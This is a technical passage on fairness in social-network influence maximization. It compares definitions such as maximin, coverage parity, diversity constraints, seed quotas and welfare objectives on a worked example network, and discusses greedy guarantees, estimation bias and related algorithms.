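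| 16.7 to 52 points | A1 and B1 | 33% | 50% | 6 |

With a tolerance of 15 points, the campaign would have to seed one of B1's contacts instead of B1. Switching to B1 would help group B without hurting group A, but it would widen the gap beyond 15 points.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that parity can have this effect whether it is exact or allows any tolerance below 100 points. The Harvard slides give a numerical example of their construction, with two groups of nine, two seeds, p = 0.5 and a tolerance of 25 points. Without the parity requirement, the best seeds reach 56% of the red group and 22% of the blue group, a gap of 33 points. To get within the tolerance, the campaign has to replace the red hub with one of its contacts. Coverage then falls to 36% in the red group and 17% in the blue group. The blue group loses too because some of its members would have heard from the red hub.

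The best reply applies to information that people compete over. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* observes that well-connected job seekers are likely to fill lucrative openings sooner than others. Suppose the example network is spreading news of a single vacancy. With A1 and B1 as seeds, an average of six people hear about it, four of them in group A. With A2 and B2, an average of four hear, three of them in group A, which matches the group's three-quarters share of the population. Fewer members of group A hear about the vacancy, but those who do face less competition, so the lower coverage need not harm the group. This reply fails for health advice or a landslide warning, because one person's knowledge doesn't make the information less useful to anyone else. A campaign that uses parity for such information should check whether another seed set would give every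 group at least as much.

Exact parity is also impractical because usually no seed set meets it. In the example network, A2 and B2 give equal coverage only because p is exactly 0.5. At p = 0.51, A2 would reach 25.3% of group A while B2 still reached 25% of group B, and no other pair would give equal coverage either. Only informing nobody would satisfy the requirement. Since p is usually a guess, a campaign has little reason to insist on exact equality. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that exact parity is easily infeasible for a fixed seed set, so they draw the seeds by lottery to make coverage equal on average over the draws. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* shows that coverage can still be very unequal in single cascades when the averages are equal.

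The tolerance can be a difference or a ratio. If one group's coverage is 1% and another's is 4%, the difference is 3 percentage points, but members of the second group are four times as likely to be reached. Becker and colleagues use a ratio, requiring each group's coverage to be at least a fraction β of every other group's. A difference is easier to explain, but it can make a large disparity look harmless when coverage is low everywhere.

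### Giving each group what it could achieve alone

Diversity constraints start from a group's own abilities. Let k_C be group C's proportional share of the seeds, k · |C| / n, rounded to a whole number. Imagine that the group leaves the network with these seeds and keeps only the ties among its own members. The constraint is

σ(S; C) ≥ the highest spread that k_C seeds could achieve within C alone.

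Every group must meet its own minimum, and the campaign then maximizes total spread.

Tsang and colleagues derive this from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody would do better by refusing it. Similarly, no group should be able to do better by running its own campaign with its share of the budget. The slides give an example with five seeds, p = 0.25 and groups of nine and six people. With their shares of three and two seeds, the groups could inform 4.5 and 2.5 people on their own, so the campaign must inform at least that many in each.

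A group's share of the seeds is rarely a whole number, and how it is rounded can determine whether the constraints can be met. In the example network, group A's share of two seeds is 1.5 and group B's is 0.5. Tsang and colleagues round up to ensure that each group receives its fair share. Group A is then entitled to the 7 people that two seeds could reach within it, and group B to the 2 that one seed could reach. Reaching 7 people in group A requires seeding both A1 and A2, which leaves no seed for group B, so no pair of seeds can satisfy both constraints.

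Rahmattalabi and colleagues round down. Group A is then entitled to have 4 people informed, the number one seed could reach, and group B is entitled to none. Plain greedy selection informs 7 people in group A and none in group B, so the seeds that prompted the complaint count as fair. No choice of seeds counts as fair under the other rounding.

Both conventions need checking before use. When shares are rounded down, any group with fewer than n/k members is entitled to nothing. This affects groups of fewer than eight people in the example network, and groups of up to four in a network of 65 people with 15 seeds, about the size of the networks of homeless young people. But non-overlapping groups can always get what they are owed, because the campaign could give each group its rounded-down number of seeds and place them as the group itself would, and ties to other groups could only add to the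 spread. When shares are rounded up, they can add up to more seeds than the campaign has. One remedy, which the slides include in their formula, is to promise each group only a fraction α of its minimum. With A1 and B1 as seeds, group A gets 4 of the 7 people it is owed and group B gets all it is owed, so the largest α that works is 4/7.

The more basic objection is that diversity constraints don't aim to reduce inequality. A group with few ties could achieve little alone, so the constraints guarantee it little. If the four people in group B all had ties to one another, the group's guaranteed coverage with one seed would be 81% instead of 50%, although its members would need the information no more than before.

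Four seeds in the example network show the effect without rounding, since the groups' shares are exactly three seeds for A and one for B. Greedy selection would choose A1, A2, B1 and B2, covering 58% of group A and 75% of group B. But that informs only 7 people in group A, which could inform 7.5 with three seeds of its own. Meeting the constraint therefore means moving the seed from B2 to one of the contacts in group A, where it adds half a person. Total spread falls from 10 to 9.5, and the lowest group coverage falls from 58% to 50%.

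Rahmattalabi and colleagues construct a more extreme case, with a hub and its eight contacts in one group, three people with no ties in the other, and four seeds. At p = 0.9, the seeds with the highest total spread reach 91% of the large group and all of the small one. Diversity constraints entitle the small group to only one seed, so coverage changes to 93% of the large group and 33% of the small one. The gap grows from 9 to 60 percentage points, and in this network it grows whenever p is above 4/7.

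Supporters can answer that the constraints only set a minimum, so the campaign can still do more for weaker groups. In the networks of homeless young people, the algorithm for diversity constraints came close to the maximin algorithm on the coverage of the worst-covered group, even though it didn't aim for that. This may also hold in similar networks, but the constructed examples show that it isn't guaranteed. Whether diversity constraints or maximin is fairer therefore depends mainly on whether a lack of ties weakens a group's claim. It plausibly does if the groups pooled their own money and could have run separate campaigns, but that is much harder to accept if the lack of ties results from the exclusion that the campaign is supposed to correct.

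### Fair access to the seeds themselves

A proportional seed quota ignores coverage and counts seeds:

|S ∩ C| / k = |C| / n for every group C.

Each group's share of the seeds then equals its share of the population. Checking this doesn't require knowing p or even the ties.

*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* relates the distinction between quotas and coverage to an older one between procedural justice, which concerns how people make a decision, and distributive justice, which concerns who benefits from it. According to Wang and colleagues, Stoica and Chaintreau call the two aims fairness for early adopters and fairness in outreach.

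Access matters in its own right when being a seed is a benefit. Saxena and colleagues note that early access to information or products can help people gain trust and establish themselves as influencers, and that companies pay influencers. Access also matters because it affects when groups receive information. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, give the example of an HIV awareness campaign whose seeds come mostly from some groups, which then learn critical facts much earlier than the rest. Final coverage doesn't measure this advantage.

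In the example network, the exact quota would be 1.5 seeds for group A and 0.5 for group B. The campaign can take both seeds from group A or one from each group, and either choice is half a seed away from the quota. Comparing the share of each group's members who are seeds doesn't break the tie, because the shares are 17% and 0% in the first case and 8% and 25% in the second, a difference of 17 percentage points both times. Farnadi and colleagues allow each group's number of seeds to differ from its exact share by a tolerance of less than one seed, and a tolerance of one half would accept both choices. So plain greedy selection meets the quota as well as A1 and B1 do. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* shows that its rounding method can add at most 1/|A| + 1/|B| to the difference in access between two groups. That is negligible for groups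 of thousands, but 33 percentage points for groups of twelve and four.

The main objection is that equal access doesn't produce equal outcomes. With four seeds in the example network, the quota gives three to group A and one to group B, exactly a quarter of each group. Even with the best seeds the quota allows, coverage is 63% in group A and 50% in group B.

In some networks, no choice of seeds achieves both kinds of fairness. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* gives an example with six people, in which each seed adds one point to their own score and one to each contact's. The three people in one group all have ties to one another. In the other, two people have a tie to each other and the third is isolated. One well-placed seed per group gives an average score of 1 in the first group and 2/3 in the second. Making the isolated person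 a seed as well equalizes the scores, but then two thirds of the second group are seeds and only one third of the first. The conflict comes entirely from the ties, because if information didn't spread, equal access would always mean equal outcomes in this model.

A quota can also be met with a token seed. If the campaign must take one seed from each group, either B1 or B2 meets the quota for group B, but choosing B2 gives the group half the coverage. A quota is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about coverage, though the two can be combined. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* first limits the difference in access and then looks for the smallest difference in outcomes within that limit. Where seeds receive pay or training, a quota gives each group a share of those benefits, which people who hear the news second-hand don't get.

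### Groups or individuals

Group coverage is an average, so it doesn't show whether some members never hear the information. With A1 and B1 as seeds, half of group B hears it on average. B1 always hears it, each of B1's contacts hears it half the time, and B2 never hears it.

Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019), in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, apply maximin to individuals instead. They choose seeds to maximize the lowest probability that anyone in the network has of receiving the information. They prove that this limits the gap in access between well-connected and poorly connected people, while maximizing total spread does not.

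The example network has four separate clusters, so any two seeds leave some people with no chance of hearing the information. Individual maximin therefore scores every pair zero and gives no basis for choosing between them. With four seeds, the best choice by this measure is A1, A2, B1 and B2, which gives everyone at least an even chance. With the same budget, diversity constraints and proportional quotas both leave out B2, because they entitle group B to only one seed and B1 is the better one.

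Rahmattalabi and colleagues define fairness between groups rather than individuals because campaigns can't always reach isolated people effectively. Discrimination law and most public commitments also concern fairness between groups. But a campaign that reports only group coverage should not claim that everyone had a chance to hear. A practical compromise is to select seeds by a group rule and then list the people who have almost no chance of hearing, so that someone can contact them another way.

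Elsewhere in computer science, individual fairness usually means treating similar individuals similarly, as Dong and colleagues define it. Choosing seeds almost always violates this. For example, A1's six contacts have identical positions in the network, but if one of them becomes a seed, that person is certain to hear the information and the other five are not.

### Choosing a definition

The choice of definition depends on what people lose by not hearing, whether they compete over the information, and whether being a seed is valuable. Rahmattalabi and colleagues note, for example, that leaving a vulnerable community out of suicide prevention may do more harm than leaving it out of a campaign for healthier living. That favours maximin for suicide prevention, even if it considerably reduces total spread. The campaign's organisers should settle on a definition, including the tolerance and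 the rounding, before they see which seeds each version would select. Otherwise they could pick whichever version allows the seeds they already prefer.

The welfare objective in the table applies a concave function to each group's coverage and adds up the results, weighted by group size. Because the function is concave, gains count for more in groups with low coverage.

| Definition | What it protects | What it ignores | Can it be impossible to meet? | Where it suits |
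|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The group with the lowest coverage | How much other groups lose | No, but every choice ties at zero if some group must go unreached | Health and safety information, where missing out is serious and nobody competes |
| Exact coverage parity | Equal average chances for all groups | How low the shared coverage is | Yes, usually, unless a lottery picks the seeds | Jobs, grants and other things people compete for |
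| Coverage parity within a tolerance | A limit on the coverage gap | Whether another choice would be better for every group | Yes, if the tolerance is small | Campaigns with a legal or public limit on disparities |
| Diversity constraints | What each group could achieve with its share of the seeds | Inequality that comes from having few ties; with rounding down, also very small groups | Yes with rounding up; no with rounding down, if groups don't overlap | Groups that share a budget and could have run separate campaigns |
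| Proportional seed quotas | Access to the role of seed | Coverage | Exactly, yes, unless the shares are whole numbers; to within one seed, no, if groups don't overlap | Paid or trained seeds, early access, or unknown p |
| Welfare objective | A balance between total spread and groups with low coverage, set by the parameter a | Any fixed minimum for a group or limit on the gap | No | Campaigns that want to compare several compromises before committing to one |

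## Changing what greedy selection maximises

Greedy selection leaves out group B in the example network because every person counts equally and a seed in group A informs more people. The welfare objective keeps the greedy procedure but changes how much each person counts. Rahmattalabi and colleagues took it from welfare economics, where economists use such functions to study trade-offs between equality and efficiency. If u_C(S) is the coverage of group C with the seed set S, the aim is to find the k seeds with the highest value of

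W(S) = Σ |C| · u_C(S)^a / a,

where the sum runs over all groups and a is at most 1. At a = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of u_C(S) replaces u_C(S)^a / a. At a = 1, W is the total spread. For a between 0 and 1, dividing by a doesn't change which seed set wins, so the welfare figures below leave it out.

One more informed person in group C raises W by about u_C^(a−1), whatever the group's size. Suppose one group has 10% coverage and another has 40%. At a = 0.5, an extra person in the first group raises W by twice as much as one in the second. The ratio is 4 at a = 0 and 16 at a = −1. It is about a million at a = −9, a value that Rahmattalabi and colleagues use in a study of landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska.

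They prove that once a is low enough, the best seed set satisfies leximin, a stricter form of maximin that breaks ties in the lowest coverage by comparing the second lowest, and so on. The case a = 0 is close to proportional fairness, a rule for sharing bandwidth. Under that rule, the percentage changes from switching to any other allocation add up to zero or less.

### The example network at a = 0.5

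With two seeds and a = 0.5, the gains in welfare are as follows.

| Candidate | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, with A1 a seed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.93 | already a seed |
| A2 | 6.00 | 2.24 |
| each contact of A1 | 5.74 | 0.42 |
| each contact of A2 | 5.20 | 1.73 |
| B1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| each contact of B1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| B2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Greedy selection takes A1 and then B1, for a welfare of 9.76, compared with 9.17 for A1 and A2. A2 informs one more person than B1, but group A already has 33% coverage by the second round, so each additional person informed there adds less to welfare.

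The choice returns to A1 and A2 when a is above about 0.64. In this network, no value of a leads to a third pair. The welfare objective therefore never selects A2 and B2, the pair that exact parity requires, and so avoids levelling down.

The value of a at which group B gets a seed depends on the ties within the group. If B1 had no contacts, group B would be four isolated people. A seed there would add only 2.00 at a = 0.5, so the second seed would go to A2. Group B would get a seed only if a were below about 0.46. The same exponent may therefore give a seed to a small group in one network but not to an equally small group in another.

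### Why the greedy guarantee survives

The coverage of a single group is monotone and submodular. Applying an increasing concave function f, such as the square root, preserves both properties. To see this, take seed sets S ⊆ T and a person v outside T. Let x be the group's coverage with S and y its coverage with T, so x ≤ y. Adding v raises the coverage by d in the first case and by e in the second, and d ≥ e because coverage is submodular. Then

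f(x + d) − f(x) ≥ f(x + e) − f(x) ≥ f(y + e) − f(y).

The first inequality holds because f is increasing, and the second because f is concave, so the same step adds less from a higher starting point. Summing such functions over groups with positive weights preserves the inequality. For a between 0 and 1, W is also zero when there are no seeds. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible welfare.

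The proof does not extend to the lowest coverage among several groups, because that is not a sum with one term for each group.

The guarantee applies only to welfare. With two seeds, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 75% of the maximum welfare, or 7.32 in the example network. A1 and A2 exceed this with 9.17, as do A1 and one of its contacts with 7.35, but both pairs leave group B with no coverage. The guarantee therefore allows greedy selection to leave a group uncovered, although it did better in this example.

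The guarantee also weakens as a falls. At a = 0.5, welfare would still be 63% of the best if every group's coverage were only 40% of what the best seeds achieve, because the square root of 0.4 is about 0.63. At a = 0.1, welfare would be 63% of the best even if every group's coverage were only 1% of what the best seeds achieve. A campaign that uses this objective still has to simulate the result and measure each group's coverage.

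### Exponents at or below zero

Rahmattalabi and colleagues state that W is submodular, and that the greedy guarantee therefore holds, for every a below 1. The guarantee does not hold in that form when a is zero or negative, because coverage cannot exceed 1 and W is therefore never positive. In the example network at a = 0, the best pair scores −16.0. Guaranteeing 63% of that value would require a score of about −10, which is higher than any pair can reach.

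The proof for greedy selection bounds the improvement over having no seeds. For positive a, this improvement equals the score, because having no seeds scores zero. When a is zero or negative, a group with no coverage contributes minus infinity, so the improvement is infinite and a percentage of it is meaningless. The procedure can also fail. In the example network, any single seed leaves one group with no coverage, so all sixteen candidates score minus infinity in round 1 and greedy selection has no basis for choosing among them.

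A simple fix is to add a small constant δ to every coverage and measure welfare as the gain over having no seeds. At a = 0, each group contributes |C| · ln((u_C + δ)/δ), which is zero without seeds, finite, increasing and concave. The guarantee applies to this new function. With δ = 0.01, greedy selection picks A1 and B1 in the example network, for a score of 58.2. The guaranteed minimum is 43.6. Choosing A1 and A2 would also exceed it, with a score of 49.0, so even at this level of aversion to inequality, the guarantee alone does not rule out leaving a group with nothing. The campaign should report δ along with a, since both affect how much an unreached group counts.

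### Six principles, and why they conflict

Rahmattalabi and colleagues defend the choice of power functions with six principles for ranking seed sets:

- Monotonicity: if some group's coverage rises and no group's falls, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: only the levels of coverage matter, not the names of the people who have them.
- Independence of unconcerned individuals: people who fare the same under two choices don't affect which choice ranks higher.
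- Affine invariance: the ranking doesn't depend on the scale used to measure coverage.
- Influence transfer: moving a seed so that poorly covered groups gain at least as many people as better-covered groups lose raises welfare.
- Utility gap reduction: if one choice has at least as high a total spread as another and a smaller coverage gap, it ranks higher.

The first four come from welfare economics, and together they leave only the functions defined above. Affine invariance needs correcting because, as written, it covers both adding the same amount to everyone's coverage and multiplying it by the same factor, and these functions satisfy only the multiplication part. For two groups of equal size at a = 0, coverage of 10% and 40% ties with 20% and 20%. After adding 10 percentage points to each group's coverage, 20% and 50% ranks above 30% and 30%.

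Influence transfer adapts the older principle that moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the richer person stays richer. Coverage can't be transferred as exactly as income, because moving a seed may add more informed people in one group than it removes from another, and ties between groups can change the coverage of a third. The adapted principle therefore uses a running total of the change in people informed, taken from the group with the lowest coverage to the group with the highest. Welfare must rise if this total never falls below zero, at least one group gains and the order of the groups stays the same. For three groups of 100 people, a change in coverage from 20%, 50% and 80% to 30%, 45% and 75% meets these conditions, because the running totals are 10, 5 and 0. Every increasing and strictly concave function of coverage satisfies this principle,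 so every a below 1 does too.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that no welfare function that meets the other five principles can also meet utility gap reduction in every network. Their counterexample has three groups of 100 people (circles, squares and diamonds) and four seeds, and information always passes along a tie. Most of the people who have ties belong to star-shaped clusters within their own group, but one cluster mixes six circles with four diamonds. The campaign can put its last seed either in a cluster of ten squares or in the mixed cluster.

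| Place of the last seed | Diamonds | Squares | Circles | Total spread | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten squares | 30% | 70% | 80% | 180 | 50 points |
| Mixed cluster | 34% | 60% | 86% | 180 | 52 points |

Both choices have the same total spread, so the principle requires the first, which has the smaller gap. But the second has higher welfare for every a below 1. The gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest coverage, while welfare depends on all three. A seed in the mixed cluster informs people in both the highest and lowest groups, but leaves fewer people informed in the group between them.

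A small change to this network shows how aversion to inequality can widen the gap. Suppose the mixed cluster has only five circles. Plain greedy selection then puts the last seed among the ten squares, which informs 180 people and leaves a gap of 50 points. At a = 0.5, greedy selection puts it in the mixed cluster instead, which informs 179 people and widens the gap to 51 points.

This is as much an objection to the principle as to the welfare objective, since the diamonds, who have the lowest coverage, gain four points. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group would accept the wider gap, but a campaign with a legal limit on disparities could exceed that limit by lowering a.

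The conflict arises only when there are ties between groups. Without them, moving one seed changes the coverage of only two groups, and Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that the welfare objective then satisfies all six principles. In their simulations, which did include such ties, gaps were smaller at lower values of a, so the counterexample shows a possible outcome rather than the usual one.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues also test the rival definitions against the principles. Exact parity and maximin each fail three, while parity within a tolerance and diversity constraints each fail five. The comparison favours welfare functions somewhat, because most of the principles come from the theory behind them. Some of the failures are also minor. For example, maximin fails influence transfer because it ranks coverage of 20%, 40% and 60% equal to coverage of 20%, 20% and 80%, but leximin would break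 the tie.

They suggest choosing the largest value of a at which the gap is acceptable, and finding it either by trying a moderate number of values or by bisection, which repeatedly halves the search range. Bisection assumes that the gap shrinks steadily as a falls, but the changed network shows that it may not, so trying a range of values is safer. The organisers can still commit in advance by fixing the acceptable gap before they see any seeds.

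### Estimating welfare in a large network

A campaign in a large network has to estimate coverage from random samples. The sample average is an unbiased estimate, but applying a concave function to it, such as the square root, makes the estimated welfare too low on average, a bias that estimates of total spread don't have. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average.

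The error is largest for groups with low coverage, which the objective is supposed to protect. Suppose a group's true coverage is 1%, so that its square root is 0.1. With 100 reverse-reachable sets for the group, the estimated square root averages 0.077, which is 23% too low. With 1,000 sets, the error is just over 1%. For a group with true coverage of 25%, the error is about 0.4% with only 100 sets.

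Rui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization*, remove most of this bias for a between 0 and 1. (Their text describes the simple estimate as too high, but Jensen's inequality, which they cite, makes it too low.) They work with q = 1 − u, the share of the group that the seeds miss, and expand the power as a series. For a = 0.5 it begins

√u = 1 − q/2 − q²/8 − q³/16 − …

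Each power of q has an unbiased estimate. The probability that n different samples all miss the seeds is qⁿ. So if the seeds miss π of a group's θ reverse-reachable sets, the estimate of qⁿ is the share of all selections of n different sets in which the seeds miss every one:

π(π − 1)…(π − n + 1) / [θ(θ − 1)…(θ − n + 1)].

Their algorithm, FIMM, combines these estimates with greedy selection:

1. For each group, draw θ targets from its members and build a reverse-reachable set for each.
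2. For every person, count how many of each group's sets contain them.
3. Use the counts and the series to calculate how much each candidate would add to welfare, and pick the best. Lazy evaluation avoids recalculating most of the gains.
4. Mark the sets that contain the new seed as covered and subtract them from everyone else's counts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are k seeds.

With enough sets, the result has, with high probability, at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible welfare. The number of sets needed grows with the number of groups and with 1/ε². It also grows as the highest group coverage approaches 100%, so the analysis assumes no group comes close to that. One inequality in the proof requires u^a to be at least 1/2, or coverage of at least 25% when a = 0.5. If a group's coverage is lower, the stated number of sets may be too small.

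The series has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm also needs a cut-off, Q, and the required number of sets grows with Q². Cutting the series short overstates the scores of groups that no one has reached, so reaching them seems to add less than it does. At a = 0.5 with ten terms, a group with zero coverage scores 0.18 instead of 0, as if 3% of its members had heard. In the example network, greedy selection with fewer than 15 terms takes A2 instead of B1, which leaves group B with nothing. The guarantee still holds, because A1 and A2 have 94% of the best welfare.

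Taking the power of a simple average leaves the bias in, but it is accurate enough when each group has plenty of samples, and it avoids the cut-off. For example, if the estimate of a group's coverage is within 10% of the truth, its square root is within about 5%.

Rui and colleagues compared FIMM with a standard method for maximizing total spread on five networks with 1,005 to 72,875 people and 42 to 1,352 groups. On data from the film-rating site Flixster, with 50 seeds, exponents of 0.7 or more made hardly any difference to fairness. The example network's switch at 0.64 fits this, though the exact threshold differs between networks. The fairness measure was based on the welfare objective itself, so the tests show that FIMM finds seeds with higher welfare, but not how far it narrows the coverage gap. Evaluating a candidate takes longer when there are more groups, and Rui and colleagues recommend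 the method only for few groups, as with gender or ethnicity.

The 2025 journal version, *A Scalable Algorithm for Fair Influence Maximization with Unbiased Estimator* by Rui, Wang and colleagues, adds an unbiased estimator for the logarithm, which covers the case a = 0. For negative objectives, it gives a separate factor of 1 + 1/e + ε, so the result is at most about 1.37 times as far below zero as the best possible value.

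This factor cannot hold in every network. If the best seeds inform everyone, the best value is 0, and any multiple of 0 is still 0, so a seed set that misses anyone is outside the factor. Finding seeds that inform everyone is NP-hard. The factor can also fail when the best seeds miss some people, even with a single group. In the worst case, greedy selection reaches 63% of the best coverage, which lowers the logarithm by 0.46. That is within a factor of 1.37 only if the best coverage is below about 29%. The factor is therefore most useful for campaigns that can reach only a small part of each group.

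### Deadlines, weights and other concave functions

A deadline, under which only people who hear within τ steps count, fits into the same framework. For any fixed outcome of the coins, a seed reaches only the people at most τ live ties away, and the rest of the proof of submodularity is unchanged. A concave function of each group's coverage by the deadline is therefore also monotone and submodular. With reverse-reachable sets, the backward search stops after τ steps.

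In the example network, a one-step deadline reduces the spread of each of A1's contacts from 2.75 to 1.5 but doesn't change the spread of the hubs, so greedy selection still chooses A1 and B1 at a = 0.5. In networks with longer paths, a deadline can change which groups need help.

Ali and colleagues, who measured how gaps vary with the deadline, also proposed a way to reduce them. According to Rahmattalabi and colleagues, they begin with an objective that penalizes the gap directly, then replace it with a sum of concave functions of the groups' coverage, with weights the campaign can choose freely. The greedy guarantee requires this replacement because adding a seed can lower the directly penalized objective but never lowers the sum.

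Rahmattalabi and colleagues object that arbitrary weights and functions violate their principles. Unequal weights, for example, break symmetry because people in different groups count differently even when coverage is equal. But a campaign may have a reason to weight groups unequally, such as a disease that is more dangerous for one of them. The weights can matter as much as the exponent. At a = 0.7 the example network's second seed goes to A2, but counting each member of group B as 1.1 people would move it back to B1. A campaign that uses such weights should publish them, since they can affect who gets the seed.

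*A General Concave Fairness Framework for Influence Maximization Based on Poverty Reward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to concave functions in general. The "poverty reward" is the extra credit for informing someone in a group with low coverage. The proof above covers any increasing concave function that is zero at zero coverage, so greedy selection can handle all of them and choosing among them is a value judgement. The square root, for instance, is infinitely steep at zero, so the first few people informed in an unreached group count for a great deal. A function with a finite slope at zero limits this bonus.

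Concave functions may still do too little for poorly connected groups. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization*, which studies the reverse problem of choosing people to stop a harmful rumour from spreading. In their example, three people are chosen from a well-known network of karate club members, divided into three communities. The smallest community accounted for 12% of the people the rumour would have reached. The welfare objective and the framework of Wang and colleagues selected the same three people, who gave that community only 9% of the protection. Coverage parity gave it 13% and maximin 20%.

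The karate club is one small network, and a lower exponent would have put more weight on the smallest community. But the example network shows the same tendency, since four people in group B need a lower exponent when all of them are isolated than when three have ties.

Fang and colleagues respond by applying the concave function to shares of the total effect. If x_C is a group's share of all the protection and n_C is the share it should have, their fairness score is

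Σ n_C^(1−a) · x_C^a, with a between 0 and 1.

Since the shares add up to 1, the score is at most 1 and equals 1 only when every group has exactly its target share. The objective is a weighted average of this score and the total effect, and varying the weight produces a range of compromises between the two.

Using shares brings back the problem of levelling down. If the same score measured ordinary spread in the example network, with each group's share of the population as its target, only A2 and B2 would score 1. The weight on the total effect prevents this. Shares also weaken the guarantee, because one group's share falls whenever another group gains. The score is therefore only approximately monotone and submodular, and greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best value minus an error term. The algorithm estimates part of this error as it runs, so nobody knows its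 size in advance.

### Weighing reach against disparity at each step

Other methods give up the guarantee altogether and balance total spread against disparity each time they add a seed. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) proposes one such method, FIMH, for hypergraphs, which are networks where one tie can join several people. In its model, information spreads for a fixed number of steps. At each step, every informed person picks one of their ties at random and informs each of its other members with a small probability.

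They define disparity as the average distance between a group's coverage and the coverage of the whole population, weighted by group size. FIMH works as follows:

1. Estimate the chance that a seed informs another person by the share of the seed's ties that include that person. This ignores anyone more than one tie away.
2. Choose the person with the highest estimated spread as the first seed, ignoring disparity. With no seeds disparity is zero, so a fairness rule would favour whoever informs the fewest people.
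3. For each remaining candidate, estimate the total spread and the disparity that would result from adding them. Measure disparity against the population's coverage before the addition, which favours candidates who help groups below that level.
4. Rescale both numbers so that they run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The ideal candidate would have a spread of 1 and a disparity of 0.
5. Add the candidate closest to this ideal in straight-line distance, and repeat from step 3.

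The table applies this rule to the choice of the second seed in the example network, using exact spreads under the independent cascade instead of FIMH's estimates. A1 is already a seed, so the population's coverage is 25%.

| Candidate | Total spread | Disparity | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 6 | 12.5 points | 0.47 |
| each contact of B1 | 5.75 | 10.9 points | 0.53 |
| B2 | 5 | 6.3 points | 0.80 |
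| each contact of A2 | 6.25 | 26.6 points | 0.87 |
| A2 | 7 | 31.3 points | 1.00 |
| each contact of A1 | 4.5 | 15.6 points | 1.07 |

The rule picks B1, as the welfare objective does at a = 0.5, and the campaign doesn't have to choose an exponent. But the rule still trades spread against fairness, at a rate set by the rescaling, which depends on the best and worst candidates. One very weak candidate can change the scale and so change which of the others wins. With the welfare objective, the organisers set the trade-off themselves and can defend it.

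Abhelakh and colleagues tested FIMH on seven hypergraphs of 242 to 1,234 people, including pupils at two French schools and people who reviewed the same kinds of restaurant, with budgets from 1 to 25. The groups were communities that an algorithm identified from people's ties, not ethnicities or genders. Summed over all budgets, FIMH's spread averaged 98% of the highest spread any method achieved, and it was never below 93%. Its disparity was on average 24.3% lower than that of MIE, the strongest method that aims only for spread, with reductions ranging from about 3% to about 40%. A version that looks two ties ahead had slightly lower disparity on average, but its spread fell to 93% of the best.

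These results suggest that weighing disparity at each step can reduce the total number of people informed only slightly, at least for communities of this kind. In the two schools, however, each seed informed only about 0.4 other people on average, so low disparity there mostly means that the seeds were spread evenly over the communities.

Low disparity can also be a sign of low reach. On two of the seven hypergraphs, choosing the people with the most ties gave lower disparity than FIMH. On one of these, made up of people answering algebra questions online, that rule informed less than half as many people as FIMH.

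## Raising the coverage of the worst-off group

Greedy selection can come close to the highest possible welfare and still leave a group with no coverage. Maximin, which maximizes the lowest coverage of any group, prevents this where the network allows it, because a seed set that misses a group scores zero. But greedy selection has no approximation guarantee for maximin, and the small example network shows why.

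The lowest coverage there can be at most 1/3, which seeding A1 and B1 achieves. Suppose greedy selection adds, in each round, the person who most raises the lowest coverage. One seed can inform people in only one of the two groups, so the lowest coverage after round 1 is 0 whoever is chosen. All sixteen people tie, and the result depends on how the tie is broken.

| First seed | Lowest coverage after the best second pick |
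|---|---|
| A1, B1 or a contact of B1 | 33% |
| A2 or B2 | 25% |
| a contact of A1 | 23% |
| a contact of A2 | 19% |

Only four of the sixteen possible first picks lead to 1/3.

The greedy guarantee fails here because the lowest coverage is not submodular. B1 adds nothing to an empty seed set but adds 1/3 once A1 is a seed, and under submodularity its gain could not grow. Tsang and colleagues prove that the lowest coverage is not submodular with an example of four people in two groups. The proof of the greedy guarantee requires that in every round some member of the best seed set closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. In this example, A1 and B1 together close the whole gap, but neither closes any of it alone.

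Breaking ties in favor of the person with the highest total spread would solve this case, since A1 would be chosen first and B1 second. But greedy selection can also fail badly when good and bad choices aren't tied. In *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues give an example with two abstract functions, which translates into the following network. Two groups have 100 people each, two seeds can be chosen, and every link passes the information on. Each group has a hub linked to 49 other members. Of the remaining 50 people in each group, 48 have no links and two have one link each, to a counterpart in the other group.

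A seed at either end of such a tie informs one person in each group and raises the lowest coverage to 1%, while seeding a hub leaves it at 0%. Greedy selection therefore picks someone from one cross-group pair and then someone from the other, and ends at 2%, whereas seeding the two hubs would have given 50%. With larger groups, the greedy result can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible result.

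### More groups than seeds

Krause and colleagues also prove that if the number of objectives is unrestricted, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the highest achievable minimum across the objectives, unless P = NP.

This arises in a network built from set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k of the given sets together contain every element. As in the encoding of maximum coverage, there is a person for each set and a crowd for each element, but here each crowd is a separate group. The people who stand for sets form one more group. Then k seeds can reach every group exactly when k sets cover every element. If k sets do cover every element, an algorithm that guarantees even a billionth of the highest possible coverage for the worst-off group has to return a seed set whose lowest coverage is above zero. If no k sets do, every seed set has a lowest coverage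 of zero. Checking whether the lowest coverage is above zero would therefore solve set cover.

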